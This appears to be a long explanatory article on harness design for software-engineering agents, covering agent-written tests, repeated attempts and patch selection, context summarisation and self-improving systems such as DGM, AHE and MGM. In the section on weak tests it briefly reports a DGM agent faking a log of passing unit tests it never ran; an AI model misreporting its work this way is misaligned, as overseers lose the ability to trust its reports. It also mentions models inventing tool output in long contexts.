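*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models tested their work on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models had only a shell, and the harness's prompt briefly recommended testing edge cases.

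| Model | Runs with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still ranked near the top, but this is weak evidence about the value of tests because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing solved and unsolved tasks has a similar problem. Agents ran their new tests an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved, probably because harder tasks need more checking.

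Chen and colleagues therefore ran four of the models again with different instructions. They told two to write at least one new test file and the other two not to write any.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved | 95% confidence interval for the change | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points | −3.7% |
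| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 started writing tests on 93.2% of the tasks, but its total stayed the same because it newly solved 27 tasks and newly failed 27 others. Gemini 3 Pro's result is less informative because the model already wrote tests for most tasks, and the instruction changed its behaviour on only 36.8%.

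Writing tests may have helped Kimi and DeepSeek modestly. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing them, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28. Kimi lost 42 and gained 31 on its 340 such tasks. But these subgroups depend on how the models behaved, and on its remaining tasks DeepSeek gained 20 solutions and lost 8. The token savings are much clearer. Without test files, Kimi processed roughly half as much text and DeepSeek about a third less. Their success rates fell by 2.6 and 1.8 points, respectively, which may be partly or entirely due to chance.

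The experiment has some weaknesses. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once per task, and some of the original runs used a different harness version or model provider. They also counted only new test files, so a run without one could still have used the project's own tests or a short check typed into the shell.

That last point may explain why the instructions made so little difference. The test files from five of the models contained 44,196 statements that printed a value and only 8,796 assertions, which check a condition automatically. The models used these files mostly to see what the code did, and a shell command can often show the same thing.

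The number of tests is also a poor measure of their quality. *SWE Atlas* (2026) grades test writing partly by deliberately breaking the code and checking whether the tests fail. Stronger models wrote fewer tests, but these were more precise and caught the right failures. DGM's Polyglot harness selects the passing attempt with the most passed tests, so it can reward a model for writing many easy tests.

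### Closing checks in later harnesses

Some later systems have added checks that run when the model tries to finish. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AHE, a system in which one agent repeatedly revises another agent's harness. The harness started with only a shell tool, and both agents used GPT-5.4. Over ten iterations, the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

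AHE wrote a hook, a piece of code that runs when the model tries to end the task, which forces one last check modelled on how the benchmark grades the result. It also expanded the shell tool to 1,364 lines. The new version displays relevant requirements from nearby files and includes a "publish guard" that affects when the agent finishes. Lin and colleagues added parts of the evolved harness to the initial one separately:

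| Harness | All tasks | Medium (55) | Hard (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| With the evolved middleware, including the closing check | 71.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| With the evolved shell tool, including the publish guard | 73.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |

The middleware's overall gain equals two tasks out of 89, so it could easily be noise. The shell tool did better on medium tasks, but the improvement can't all be attributed to the publish guard because the tool changed in other ways too. On hard tasks, Lin and colleagues found that the guard ended some attempts too early, while the closing check used extra turns. The complete harness also contained written lessons and instructions that called for similar checks, so the agent sometimes verified the same work repeatedly.

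AHE's instructions prohibited inferring the benchmark's test cases from the records of earlier attempts, and the revising agent couldn't change the program that graded the tasks. These rules are stricter than DGM's, but a final check that imitates the grader could still suit one benchmark better than another. On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved harness solved 75.6% of the tasks, two more tasks than the initial harness (75.2%), and used 12% fewer tokens.

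## Several attempts and the choice among them

A check before submission can only accept or reject the patch that the agent has just written. In both DGM runs, the agents also changed themselves to attempt each task up to three times and submit one of the resulting patches. The selector, the part of the harness that chooses which patch to submit, can use test scores, a model's judgement or a fixed rule.

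### DGM's design on SWE-bench

The best SWE-bench agent handles a task in six steps:

1. The harness prepares a summary of the repository's regression tests and uses it for every candidate.
2. The model attempts the task in a new conversation. Before the second and third attempts, the harness restores the original code.
3. The harness checks the form of the patch. An empty or test-only patch doesn't become a candidate, but it still uses up one of the three attempts.
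4. The harness runs the regression tests on each valid patch and stores the patch, the test report and the score.
5. The patch with the highest score wins. If several patches share that score, a model compares them, using the tie-breaking function from the starting code.
6. The harness restores the original code again and applies the winning patch.

The loop stops after three attempts or three valid patches. Each attempt yields at most one valid patch, so the patch limit never ends the loop early. The agent always makes three full attempts, even if the first patch passes every regression test. Before this self-modification, it stopped at the first valid patch.

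Ties are probably common, because two patches that both leave existing behaviour intact get the same score whether or not they fix the bug. When patches tie, the model chooses between them.

The last self-modification in the lineage changed the prompt for later attempts. Until then, the prompt had asked for "a different approach" without including the earlier patch, so the model had no record of what to avoid. The final version includes every valid patch so far, with its test score and report, and asks for a new solution that addresses the limitations of the earlier ones or explores another approach. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by the system's co-developer Sakana AI, describes this as a history of what the agent tried and why it failed. But some of those patches may be correct, because the agent keeps making attempts after one succeeds.

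### The Polyglot version

The Polyglot agent stops at the first attempt that passes its tests. If each attempt has a 35% chance of passing, it makes an average of

$$1 + 0.65 + 0.65^2 \approx 2.07$$

attempts per exercise instead of three. The saving depends on trusting the tests, since a wrong solution that passes them ends the search.

If no attempt passes, the harness submits the last one, even if an earlier attempt passed more tests. Because the prompt leaves out the earlier patches, the model can't easily copy an earlier solution, but it can't build on one either.

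### The probability of success

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.35$ and $k = 3$, this is about 0.73. A fourth attempt would add almost 10 percentage points, but a tenth would add less than one.

The harness can submit only one patch, so it also has to pick a correct one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, express the final success rate as a product:

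$$P(\text{solved}) = P(\text{a candidate is correct}) \times P(\text{the choice is correct} \mid \text{a candidate is correct}).$$

If the selector picks a correct patch in 70% of the cases where one exists, the agent solves 0.73 × 0.70 ≈ 0.51 of the tasks. A random choice solves 0.35, the same as a single attempt, which means it picks a correct patch in 48% of those cases. A selector that does worse than 48% therefore makes three attempts worse than one.

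### Correlated attempts and weak tests

The figure of 0.73 assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that the model has a 70% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 35%, but three attempts produce a correct patch on only

$$0.5 \times (1-0.3^3) \approx 49\%$$

of the tasks.

Real attempts are strongly correlated in this way. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ran two models three times each on all of SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax-M2.7 solved an average of 75.5% of the tasks per attempt. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally difficult, at least one of three attempts would succeed on 98.5% of the tasks, but the measured figure was 82.2%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which averaged 72.6%, the same calculation gives 97.9%, but the measured figure was 80.6%.

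*EGSS* (2026) warns that several attempts may produce the same plausible but incorrect fix, in which case a majority vote picks the wrong patch.

Weak tests lower the chance of choosing correctly. To see how much, suppose that correct patches always pass the tests and that the harness picks at random among the patches that pass. If no patch passes, the task fails anyway. With three independent attempts at $p = 0.35$, the results are:

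| Share of wrong patches that pass the tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Half | 50% |
| 90% | 37% |
| All | 35% |

Tests that let half of the wrong patches through are therefore about as good as the 70% selector above, while tests that let 90% through are nearly useless. Regression tests may often be closer to 90%.

The test report may also be wrong. Sakana AI found cases where a DGM agent faked a log of passing unit tests it had not run, and later treated the log as real. If this happened during the regression tests, a bad patch could get the highest score.

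*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) selects a patch by comparing the candidates with one another, without using test results. Out of 371 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, it selected a patch that passed the tests for 87, about 24 more than a random choice. It takes a few milliseconds per bug. But selection by agreement works only if correct patches resemble each other more than wrong ones do, so it is vulnerable to the shared mistakes that *EGSS* describes.

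### Reusing earlier attempts

Once the model receives earlier patches, its attempts are no longer independent. The chance that at least one of three succeeds becomes

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3),$$

where $p_2$ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds after the first has failed, and $p_3$ is the chance that the third succeeds after both have failed. With $p_1 = 0.35$, the total rises to 80% if the test reports help the model and the later chances are both 0.45. It falls to 53% if the model tends to repeat its mistakes and the later chances are both 0.15.

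Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found that models often repeat themselves when they build on their own answers. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, the model became stuck within four steps in 53.8% of runs, in a set of similar answers that it was unlikely to leave. Alternating between two models reduced this share by 21.2 percentage points. The runs then reached a correct answer on 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than independent attempts did with the same amount of computation.

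Those experiments used maths problems and games, and the models got no outside feedback. DGM's prompt includes test reports, which can give the model a reason to abandon a bad idea. But the reports give no such reason when a wrong patch passes every regression test.

DGM has some protection because it keeps the earlier patches as candidates. A method that replaces each answer with a revised one can lose a correct answer. If $r$ is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and $d$ is the share of correct answers that it spoils, Yang, Li and colleagues show that revision helps only when

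$$p < \frac{r}{r+d}.$$

If revision fixes 10% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of correct ones, it lowers the score of any model that was right more than two thirds of the time before revision. In DGM, the first patch is still available after a bad second attempt, but the selector has to choose it.

An agent can also start a new attempt from a saved state of its machine. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested a search that saves full snapshots of the agent's environment, including installed packages and databases, and resumes from promising ones. On 25 hard command-line tasks, this search solved 6, while starting afresh solved 17. Snapshots did help on a task designed to store progress in a database outside the code repository. Restoring the full snapshot succeeded in four of five attempts, while restoring only the source code succeeded in none.

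### Results for different selectors

Even a perfect selector, which would pick a correct patch whenever one exists, would raise recent models' scores on SWE-bench Verified only a little, and model-based selectors have achieved only a small part of that gain. Zou and colleagues used the method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) to have each model choose among its own three patches. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* itself reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5.

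| Three candidates from | Average attempt | Model's choice | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% |
| Three different models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The selectors achieved about 6%, 21% and 25% of the possible gain, respectively. MiniMax-M2.7's result is barely distinguishable from random choice. With three different models, the selected patches solved only seven more tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 alone.

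*SWE-Replay* (2026), which reuses earlier attempts to make sampling more efficient, argues that overconfidence often distorts the quality scores that models assign, which is one explanation for poor selection.

A trained selector can do much better, at least with a weaker agent. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a model that reads a patch and predicts the test report without running anything. When it chose among eight attempts by an agent that solved 55.0% of tasks in one try, the score rose to 68.2%. Two older trained selectors reached only 59.4% and 59.6% in the same comparison. The 13-point gain is far larger than those in the table above, but an agent that starts at 55% also has more tasks left to solve.

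Yang, Li and colleagues compared test-based and model-based selection on the same candidate programs. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming-contest problems, which gave 500 sets of candidates.

| Method | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Three attempts, same model chooses | 376 |
| The same, but with a fallback if the model gives no usable choice | 437 |
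| Three attempts, public example tests choose | 453 |

The model's choice appears to be worse than a single attempt, but most of the loss came from the harness submitting nothing when the model returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases recovered 61 correct answers at no extra cost. Choosing with public examples still did better, and it cost less because no model had to read the programs. But these examples specify what the new program should do, while DGM's regression tests generally don't specify the correct behavior for an unfixed bug.

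Mixed selectors combine both kinds of evidence. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, describe a common four-stage design for SWE-bench:

1. A trained model scores every attempt, and the harness keeps the better half.
2. The harness runs existing regression tests on the remaining patches.
3. A model writes new tests for the issue, and the harness runs those too.
4. The model scores from the first stage decide among the survivors.

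With 16 attempts by DeepSWE-Preview, an open coding model, this procedure solved 59.3% of SWE-bench Verified. It used about 1,050,000 tokens per task to check the patches and 850,000 to produce them, so counting only the attempts can miss more than half of the computation. Han and colleagues replaced the first stage with a filter that uses the model's internal activations, which were already computed when the attempts were generated. This version used 62% fewer tokens for checking and scored 60.1%.

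### Comparisons at equal cost

The main objection to repeated attempts is that they raise the score by using more computation. Three attempts cost about three times as much as one, not counting the cost of choosing among them, and the same money might pay for a stronger model or a longer single attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, raised the limit on an agent's turns in one attempt from 25 to 150, and its best model reached 61.4%.

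A comparison at equal cost gives each method the same budget in dollars or tokens, including what it spends on selection. Running DGM's initial agent three times per task with the same selector would show how much of the final agent's lead comes from repetition and how much from its better tools. Zhang and colleagues compared DGM with other ways of searching for agents, but not with this baseline. They acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the initial one, although some expensive agents scored lower than cheaper ones.

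Under SICA's utility formula, the cost of extra attempts can outweigh the gain in score. Suppose one attempt costs $2 and solves 35% of the tasks, while three cost $6 and solve 51%. The higher score adds 0.08 to the utility, but the extra $4 subtracts 0.10, and the extra time lowers the utility further.

Zou and colleagues found that making three attempts and choosing one cost 3.50 times as much as a single attempt with MiniMax-M2.7, for a gain of 0.4 points, and 4.19 times as much with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a gain of 1.7 points. Their method instead compares alternatives within a single attempt. A small model scores each action the agent proposes. When the score is low, the agent generates other actions, and the small model picks among them. The agent generated alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps.

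MiniMax-M2.7 reached 77.2% this way at 1.09 times the cost of an unchecked attempt, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. These figures exclude the cost of running the small model. Each gain is only eight or nine tasks, and repeated runs varied by about a point. For MiniMax-M2.7, Zou and colleagues chose the threshold for a low score using 202 tasks from the same benchmark, which may have inflated the result. They used a fixed threshold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its gain is more reliable evidence.

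Using a better model can also be cheaper than making repeated attempts. In Yang, Li and colleagues' programming test, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 91% to 97% when it made two attempts and used public examples to choose between them, at 5.2 cents per problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 99% with one attempt at 1.3 cents. Repeated attempts helped GLM-5 more, raising its score from 66% to 81%, but each problem then cost 21 cents.

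On open-ended optimisation problems, a few medium-length sessions can produce better results than one long session or many short ones with the same token budget. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents often improved faster than independent sampling at first and more slowly later. On a shape-packing problem, splitting a budget of 100 million tokens into three sessions beat using it all in one session by 264 Elo points and splitting it into ten by 355. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a 264-point lead corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons.

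Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, also found that it helps to divide a budget among moderately sized groups. Ten teams of ten agents did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks. These teams, running a small model, also beat a leading model on half of the tasks at equal dollar cost. In both studies a program could score every solution, which made it easy to choose the best one, but an agent fixing a bug usually has no such score.

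In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's Codex build whole programs, either alone or by dividing the work among parallel subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests and a group with subagents passed 77%. The single agent reached 75% when Lyu and colleagues added an instruction to try out the original program before writing any code. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% without that instruction, and subagents added only two percentage points.

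## Shortening the conversation history

A long attempt at a task also produces a long conversation. Suppose an agent views four files of 10,000 tokens each and runs a test suite five times, with 8,000 tokens of output per run. Those nine results total 80,000 tokens, and the harness resends them with every later request. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn.

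When the conversation exceeds the context window, the service running the model returns an error. If the harness has no way to recover, the attempt ends, possibly leaving a half-finished edit in the repository.

### DGM's summariser

DGM's starting code had no remedy for this error, so in the SWE-bench run the agent added one:

1. The harness checks whether the error message contains either of two phrases for an input that is too long.
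2. It sets aside the last two messages, which are normally the model's latest tool call and the result.
3. It collects the text of all the older messages and asks the model for a concise summary of them.
4. It builds a new history from the text of the first message, the summary and the last two messages, then sends the request again.

If the summary fails, the harness sends only the first message and the last two.

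The function discards every tool result except the latest one, although according to a comment in the code it "keeps tool results as is for accuracy". Messages are made of blocks, and tool calls and their results have their own block types. Step 3 collects only text blocks, so the summary is based on the model's remarks, without the commands it ran or their output.

Shortening the history can lose details that the agent needs later. Suppose the agent runs the tests before changing anything, and the log lists three failures: `test_login`, `test_export` and `test_cache`. The agent notes only that three tests already fail. Later the conversation grows too long, and the summary includes that note but not the test names. The agent finishes its fix and runs the tests again, and three fail: `test_login`, `test_export` and `test_signup`. The fix has broken `test_signup` and happened to repair `test_cache`,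 but the count is the same, so the agent may conclude that it broke nothing. To check, it would have to undo its fix and rerun the tests.

The summary can also preserve false information. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to make up tool calls when the context was very long, writing both the command and its output as ordinary text. DGM's summariser, which doesn't receive real tool output, would still receive this invented output. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a safeguard that checks whether each entry in a summary comes from real output or from memory the agent has already accepted, and removes unsupported reasoning. DGM's summariser couldn't make this check because it has no real output to compare with.

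Another weakness is that the shortened history applies to only one request. The function returns the model's reply but leaves the full history in place, so the next request is too long as well. As long as its retries succeed, the harness never summarises an earlier summary, but every further step involves a refused request and an extra model call. The model also has only one tool result at a time, so if it opens a file and then runs the tests, the request that includes the test log lacks the file's contents. If the latest result is too large by itself, the harness keeps summarising and retrying, because the agent set no limit on retries.

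### Four remedies

Summarising is one of four common ways to shorten a history.

| Remedy | What stays in the conversation | Main drawback | Origin in SICA and DGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | A short account of earlier steps | Needs an extra model call and can lose or distort details | DGM wrote it |
| Deleting old tool output | The model's remarks and commands | The agent may have to repeat a command | Supplied to SICA for open files only |
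| Delegating to sub-agents | Each sub-agent's answer | The main agent doesn't have the evidence behind the answer | Supplied to SICA |
| Writing notes to files | The location of the notes | Helps only if the agent rereads them | Neither wrote a tool for it |

The summariser is the only one of these tools that an agent invented. Robeyns and colleagues supplied SICA with a tool for closing files, which removes their contents from the context. They also instructed the coding sub-agent to make notes or summaries of documentation and to close long or irrelevant files, but not to save the notes. An agent with a shell can already write notes to a file, which may be why neither system built a tool for it.

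*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* describes how AHE condenses the records of earlier runs into evidence for its revising agent. This step is part of the system around the evolving harness, so it doesn't count as an invention either.

### Hiding old output compared with summarising

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether summaries help enough to justify the extra work. They ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 250 turns and three ways of handling the history. The first kept everything. The second replaced each tool result more than ten turns old with a short placeholder, leaving the model's reasoning and commands intact. The third had the model summarise 21 turns at a time and kept the latest ten in full.

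Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Old output hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
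| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Hiding old output roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups, and summaries did no better overall. Most of the differences in solve rate are within the margin of error of about three to four points. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces the solve rate, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking lost 4 points with hidden output and 9 with summaries, both statistically significant.

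Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with hidden output. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the cost.

The number of results to keep depends on the harness. In a smaller test with the OpenHands agent, keeping only ten turns of output sharply lowered the solve rate, while keeping 58 solved as many tasks as using summaries. OpenHands leaves failed retries in the history, and these use up some of the turns kept. DGM's code keeps only one result after an overflow, which is probably too few.

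Lindenbauer and colleagues also combined the methods, hiding old output from the start and summarising only after many more turns. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, this cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summarising alone. But with poorly chosen settings, the combination raised the cost.

### The effect of cached input

These savings depend on how the service charges for repeated text. Many services store the work already done on the start of a conversation and charge much less for that part when the harness sends it again. If the harness changes an early message, the service reprocesses everything from that point on at full price. For this reason, Robeyns and colleagues arranged SICA's context so that new material goes at the end.

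Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when a deletion pays. Suppose an agent deletes $B$ tokens that have $S$ tokens after them, with $R$ requests still to come. If cached input costs a fraction $c$ of the normal price, deletion saves money when

$$R\,c\,B > (1-c)\,S.$$

When cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, deleting 1,000 tokens that are followed by 5,000 others saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens per request. The service must also reprocess the 5,000 tokens once, which costs the equivalent of an extra 4,500 full-price tokens. The deletion therefore saves money only if the agent makes more than 45 further requests. This calculation holds only if the agent would act the same way with or without the deleted text.

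Hiding output once it is ten turns old changes an early part of the conversation at almost every turn, so the conversation repeatedly stops matching the cached input. Yang and colleagues measured the effect across 201 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table shows the change in cost compared with keeping the full history, first with cached input at a tenth of the normal price, then with no discount.

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
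|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all but the latest ten results | +116%, −19% | +87%, −25% | +76%, −24% |
| Hide old results in batches of ten | +5%, −22% | +12%, −4% | −14%, −33% |
| Summarise | +22%, −14% | +28%, +3% | −19%, −53% |

The first figure in each cell is closer to what commercial customers pay, since cached input costs between 2.5% and 10% of the normal rate in the price lists that Yang and colleagues cite. With cached input at 10% of the normal rate, the method that Lindenbauer and colleagues recommended roughly doubled the cost. It also did so in SWE-agent, the harness they had used, where the cost rose by 101% with the discount and fell by 29% without it.

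No method detectably changed the solve rate for Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3-Coder-30B. Summaries lowered the solve rate by 7.8 points for Qwen3.8-27B, the only model for which they were cheaper at both prices.

Some of the extra cost comes from the additional work the agent does when old output is hidden. Qwen3.6-27B fetched hidden content again about twice per run and took five more steps. Shortening the history is more worthwhile in long runs. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 171 steps, and replacing its old output with short, automatically generated summaries cut the cost by 13 to 17%, even with the discount to a tenth of the normal price. All these models ran on local servers, and Yang and colleagues calculated the costs from token counts, so actual bills could differ.

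By this reasoning, shortening the history only at the limit, as DGM's code does, is the right choice, because the cached text stays intact until then. After that, each request contains a newly written summary, so the service can reuse very little of the cached text.

### Larger windows and built-in compaction

By 2026 some models had context windows of a million tokens, but few ordinary bug fixes need that much. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of over a million tokens as 15 to 70 times the median for SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench, which puts a typical run at very roughly 14,000 to 67,000 tokens. A run of that length would also fit in the 200,000-token window of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in DGM's SWE-bench run. A summariser that runs only when the window overflows may therefore have helped on only a few tasks.

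Very long tasks still fill large context windows. Nguyen and colleagues had Kimi K2.7 write faster programs for graphics processors in the KernelBench benchmark. With the full history, 98% of the runs filled the model's 256,000-token window before the 200-step limit, half of them within about 99 steps. The resulting programs ran 1.30 times as fast as the standard versions. When the harness shortened the history at 128,000 tokens, the agent could continue, and its programs ran 2.23 times as fast as the standard versions after 200 steps.

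Many harnesses now do this automatically, a feature known as compaction. Claude Code, for example, summarises the conversation when it becomes too long. Nguyen and colleagues compared four approaches:

- A sliding window drops the oldest turns.
- Summarising uses Claude Code's own prompt.
- A two-stage method, modelled on Claude Code, clears old tool output first and summarises only if that isn't enough.
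- CliffCompaction, their own method, deletes any older tool result longer than 500 characters but keeps a short record of each command, so that the agent can run it again. At the next compaction it discards the previous shortened history instead of shortening it further.

For SWE-bench Verified, they forced compaction at only 16,000 tokens. The KernelBench runs had 400 steps and compaction at 128,000 tokens.

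| Method | SWE-bench, Kimi K2.7 | SWE-bench, GLM 5.2 | KernelBench speed-up, Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 72.8%, $0.26 | 72.9%, $0.16 | 2.86×, $21.52 |
| Summarising | 70.3%, $0.18 | 70.3%, $0.12 | 3.47×, $8.10 |
| Clearing, then summarising | 71.0%, $0.20 | 72.7%, $0.12 | 3.33×, $12.84 |
| CliffCompaction | 71.3%, $0.19 | 72.6%, $0.12 | 3.58×, $8.32 |

On SWE-bench, summarising had the lowest solve rate with both models, but the gaps were at most 2.6 points. The sliding window solved slightly more tasks than summarising but was the only method that cost more than keeping the full history, again because it keeps breaking the cache. On KernelBench, the sliding window was the least effective method, while summarising came close to CliffCompaction at about the same cost.

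Some developers now train the model to handle compaction. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes summary writing in training, because the agent's success depends on the quality of its summaries. *AutoCompact* (2026) gives the model a `compact()` action and trains it to use the action at a good moment, such as the end of a stage of work, before the context window is full. The trained model passed fewer tasks when the harness ignored its compaction requests.

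A single summary can still become inadequate as a self-improvement run accumulates results. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compares three ways of giving an agent its past attempts during a long search for better solutions. In the first tenth of the run, all three produced a new best result in about 35 to 36% of iterations. After that, the rate fell to 9.7% when one length-limited summary covered all the older attempts, 10.2% when the agent received only about six recent attempts in full, and 12.0% with "folding", which preserves access to more of the earlier attempts.

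## Written procedures and tools made for a single task

Most of the inventions so far are code, but a harness also contains text for the model to read, and a self-improving agent can rewrite that too. *HARNESS COMPASS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into guidance and structure. Guidance is text: the system prompt, tool descriptions, memory, and skills, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of job. Structure is code: tools, sub-agents, and middleware, which acts between the model's steps.

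A rule such as running the tests before finishing can be guidance, written as a sentence in the prompt, or structure, where the harness runs the tests itself. Guidance is quicker to write and can cover decisions that are hard to express in code, such as whether a fix belongs in a shared function, but the model may not follow it.

### Reading stubs and tests before writing code

The lineage of the best Polyglot agent in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM) began with a written procedure. The initial prompt contained only instructions to analyse the problem and edit the code. The agent added instructions to view the tests, the related classes and the stubs (unfinished functions that a solution has to fill in). The model must then list the required names and parameters before writing any code, and must never invent its own interface.

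This suits Polyglot because the grading tests call the solution by exact names. If a test creates a `BankAccount()` with no arguments, a solution that requires an opening balance fails, even if its arithmetic is correct.

The next two changes built the advice into the agent's workflow. One split the work into two phases. In the first, the model only reads, then lists the classes, parameters, error messages and files to change. The harness inserts this list into the prompt for the second phase, in which the model writes the code and goes through a six-point checklist. The last change added a loop that runs the tests and returns the output to the model, up to five times.

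The published code for that loop has two faults:

- It can split one command into several. The default test command, `pytest -rA --tb=short`, becomes `pytest && -rA && --tb=short`, which runs the tests and then tries to run the options as programs. A Rust command stored in the same form would become `cargo && test`, which runs no tests at all.
- It looks for the words "exit code" and a number in the output, and assumes success if it finds none. Test programs don't normally print that phrase. Unless the shell tool adds it, the loop treats failed tests as passed and stops after one round.

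The final agent solved 210 of Polyglot's 225 exercises, or 93.3%. If the loop rarely worked, most of the gain probably came from the reading procedure and the checklist, though the model could also run tests through the shell.

### How MGM compares attempts

DGM and HGM base each self-modification on one failed attempt. MGM does this only about a tenth of the time when all its methods are available. Otherwise it chooses equally between two kinds of comparison:

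- It compares one agent's attempts at two different tasks, at least one of which failed, and looks for a weakness that affects both.
- It compares two agents from different lineages on the same task. If one succeeded, the other modifies itself using the successful attempt as a reference. It copies no code, so it has to work out what the successful agent did differently and build that into its own harness.

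An exercise called `queen-attack` shows how the second method spreads a procedure. Two early agents failed it. A descendant of one of them solved it after learning to treat tests as an exact specification, including the wording of error messages. A later agent in that lineage inherited the habit. It served as the reference for a failing agent in another lineage, whose child then solved the exercise.

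A simple model in *Mendel Gödel Machine* explains why comparisons might help. Suppose a harness has 100 traits, one of them faulty, and each task depends on five. After one failure, a random guess among the five traits finds the fault 20% of the time. If a second task fails for the same reason, the fault must be among the traits that both tasks need. The average number of these is

$$1+\frac{(5-1)^2}{100-1}\approx 1.16,$$

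so a guess now succeeds at least 86% of the time. The argument assumes that the two failures share a cause. If they don't, the comparison can point to the wrong trait.

The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each run had 200 task attempts and 24 self-modifications. The table gives scores on a Polyglot subset of about 60 exercises.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Initial agent | 50.8% |
| HGM, which uses single failures only | 77.9% |
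| MGM without comparisons between tasks | 79.7% |
| MGM without comparisons between lineages | 74.6% |
| Complete MGM | 93.2% |

The version without comparisons between lineages scored lower than HGM, which makes no comparisons of either kind, but the gap is only about two exercises and is probably noise. The complete system's lead of at least 13 points is less likely to be noise, though the high cost of the runs limited how often they could be repeated.

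The Polyglot harness also raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks from 41.7% to 55.0%, while HGM's harness reached 43.3%. This suggests that reading the existing interface first helps beyond short exercises.

On SWE-bench Verified, MGM mostly wrote code that structures the model's work. The published change extracts the names of failing tests, tries to trace each one to the code responsible, and gives the result to the model before the model edits anything. It also records which files the model has viewed and removes edits to files that seem unrelated to the issue. The tracing code concentrates on generating documentation from comments in source code, which Sphinx's autodoc feature does. Since so many of the 60 tasks come from Sphinx, this code probably suits the benchmark better than ordinary bug fixing.

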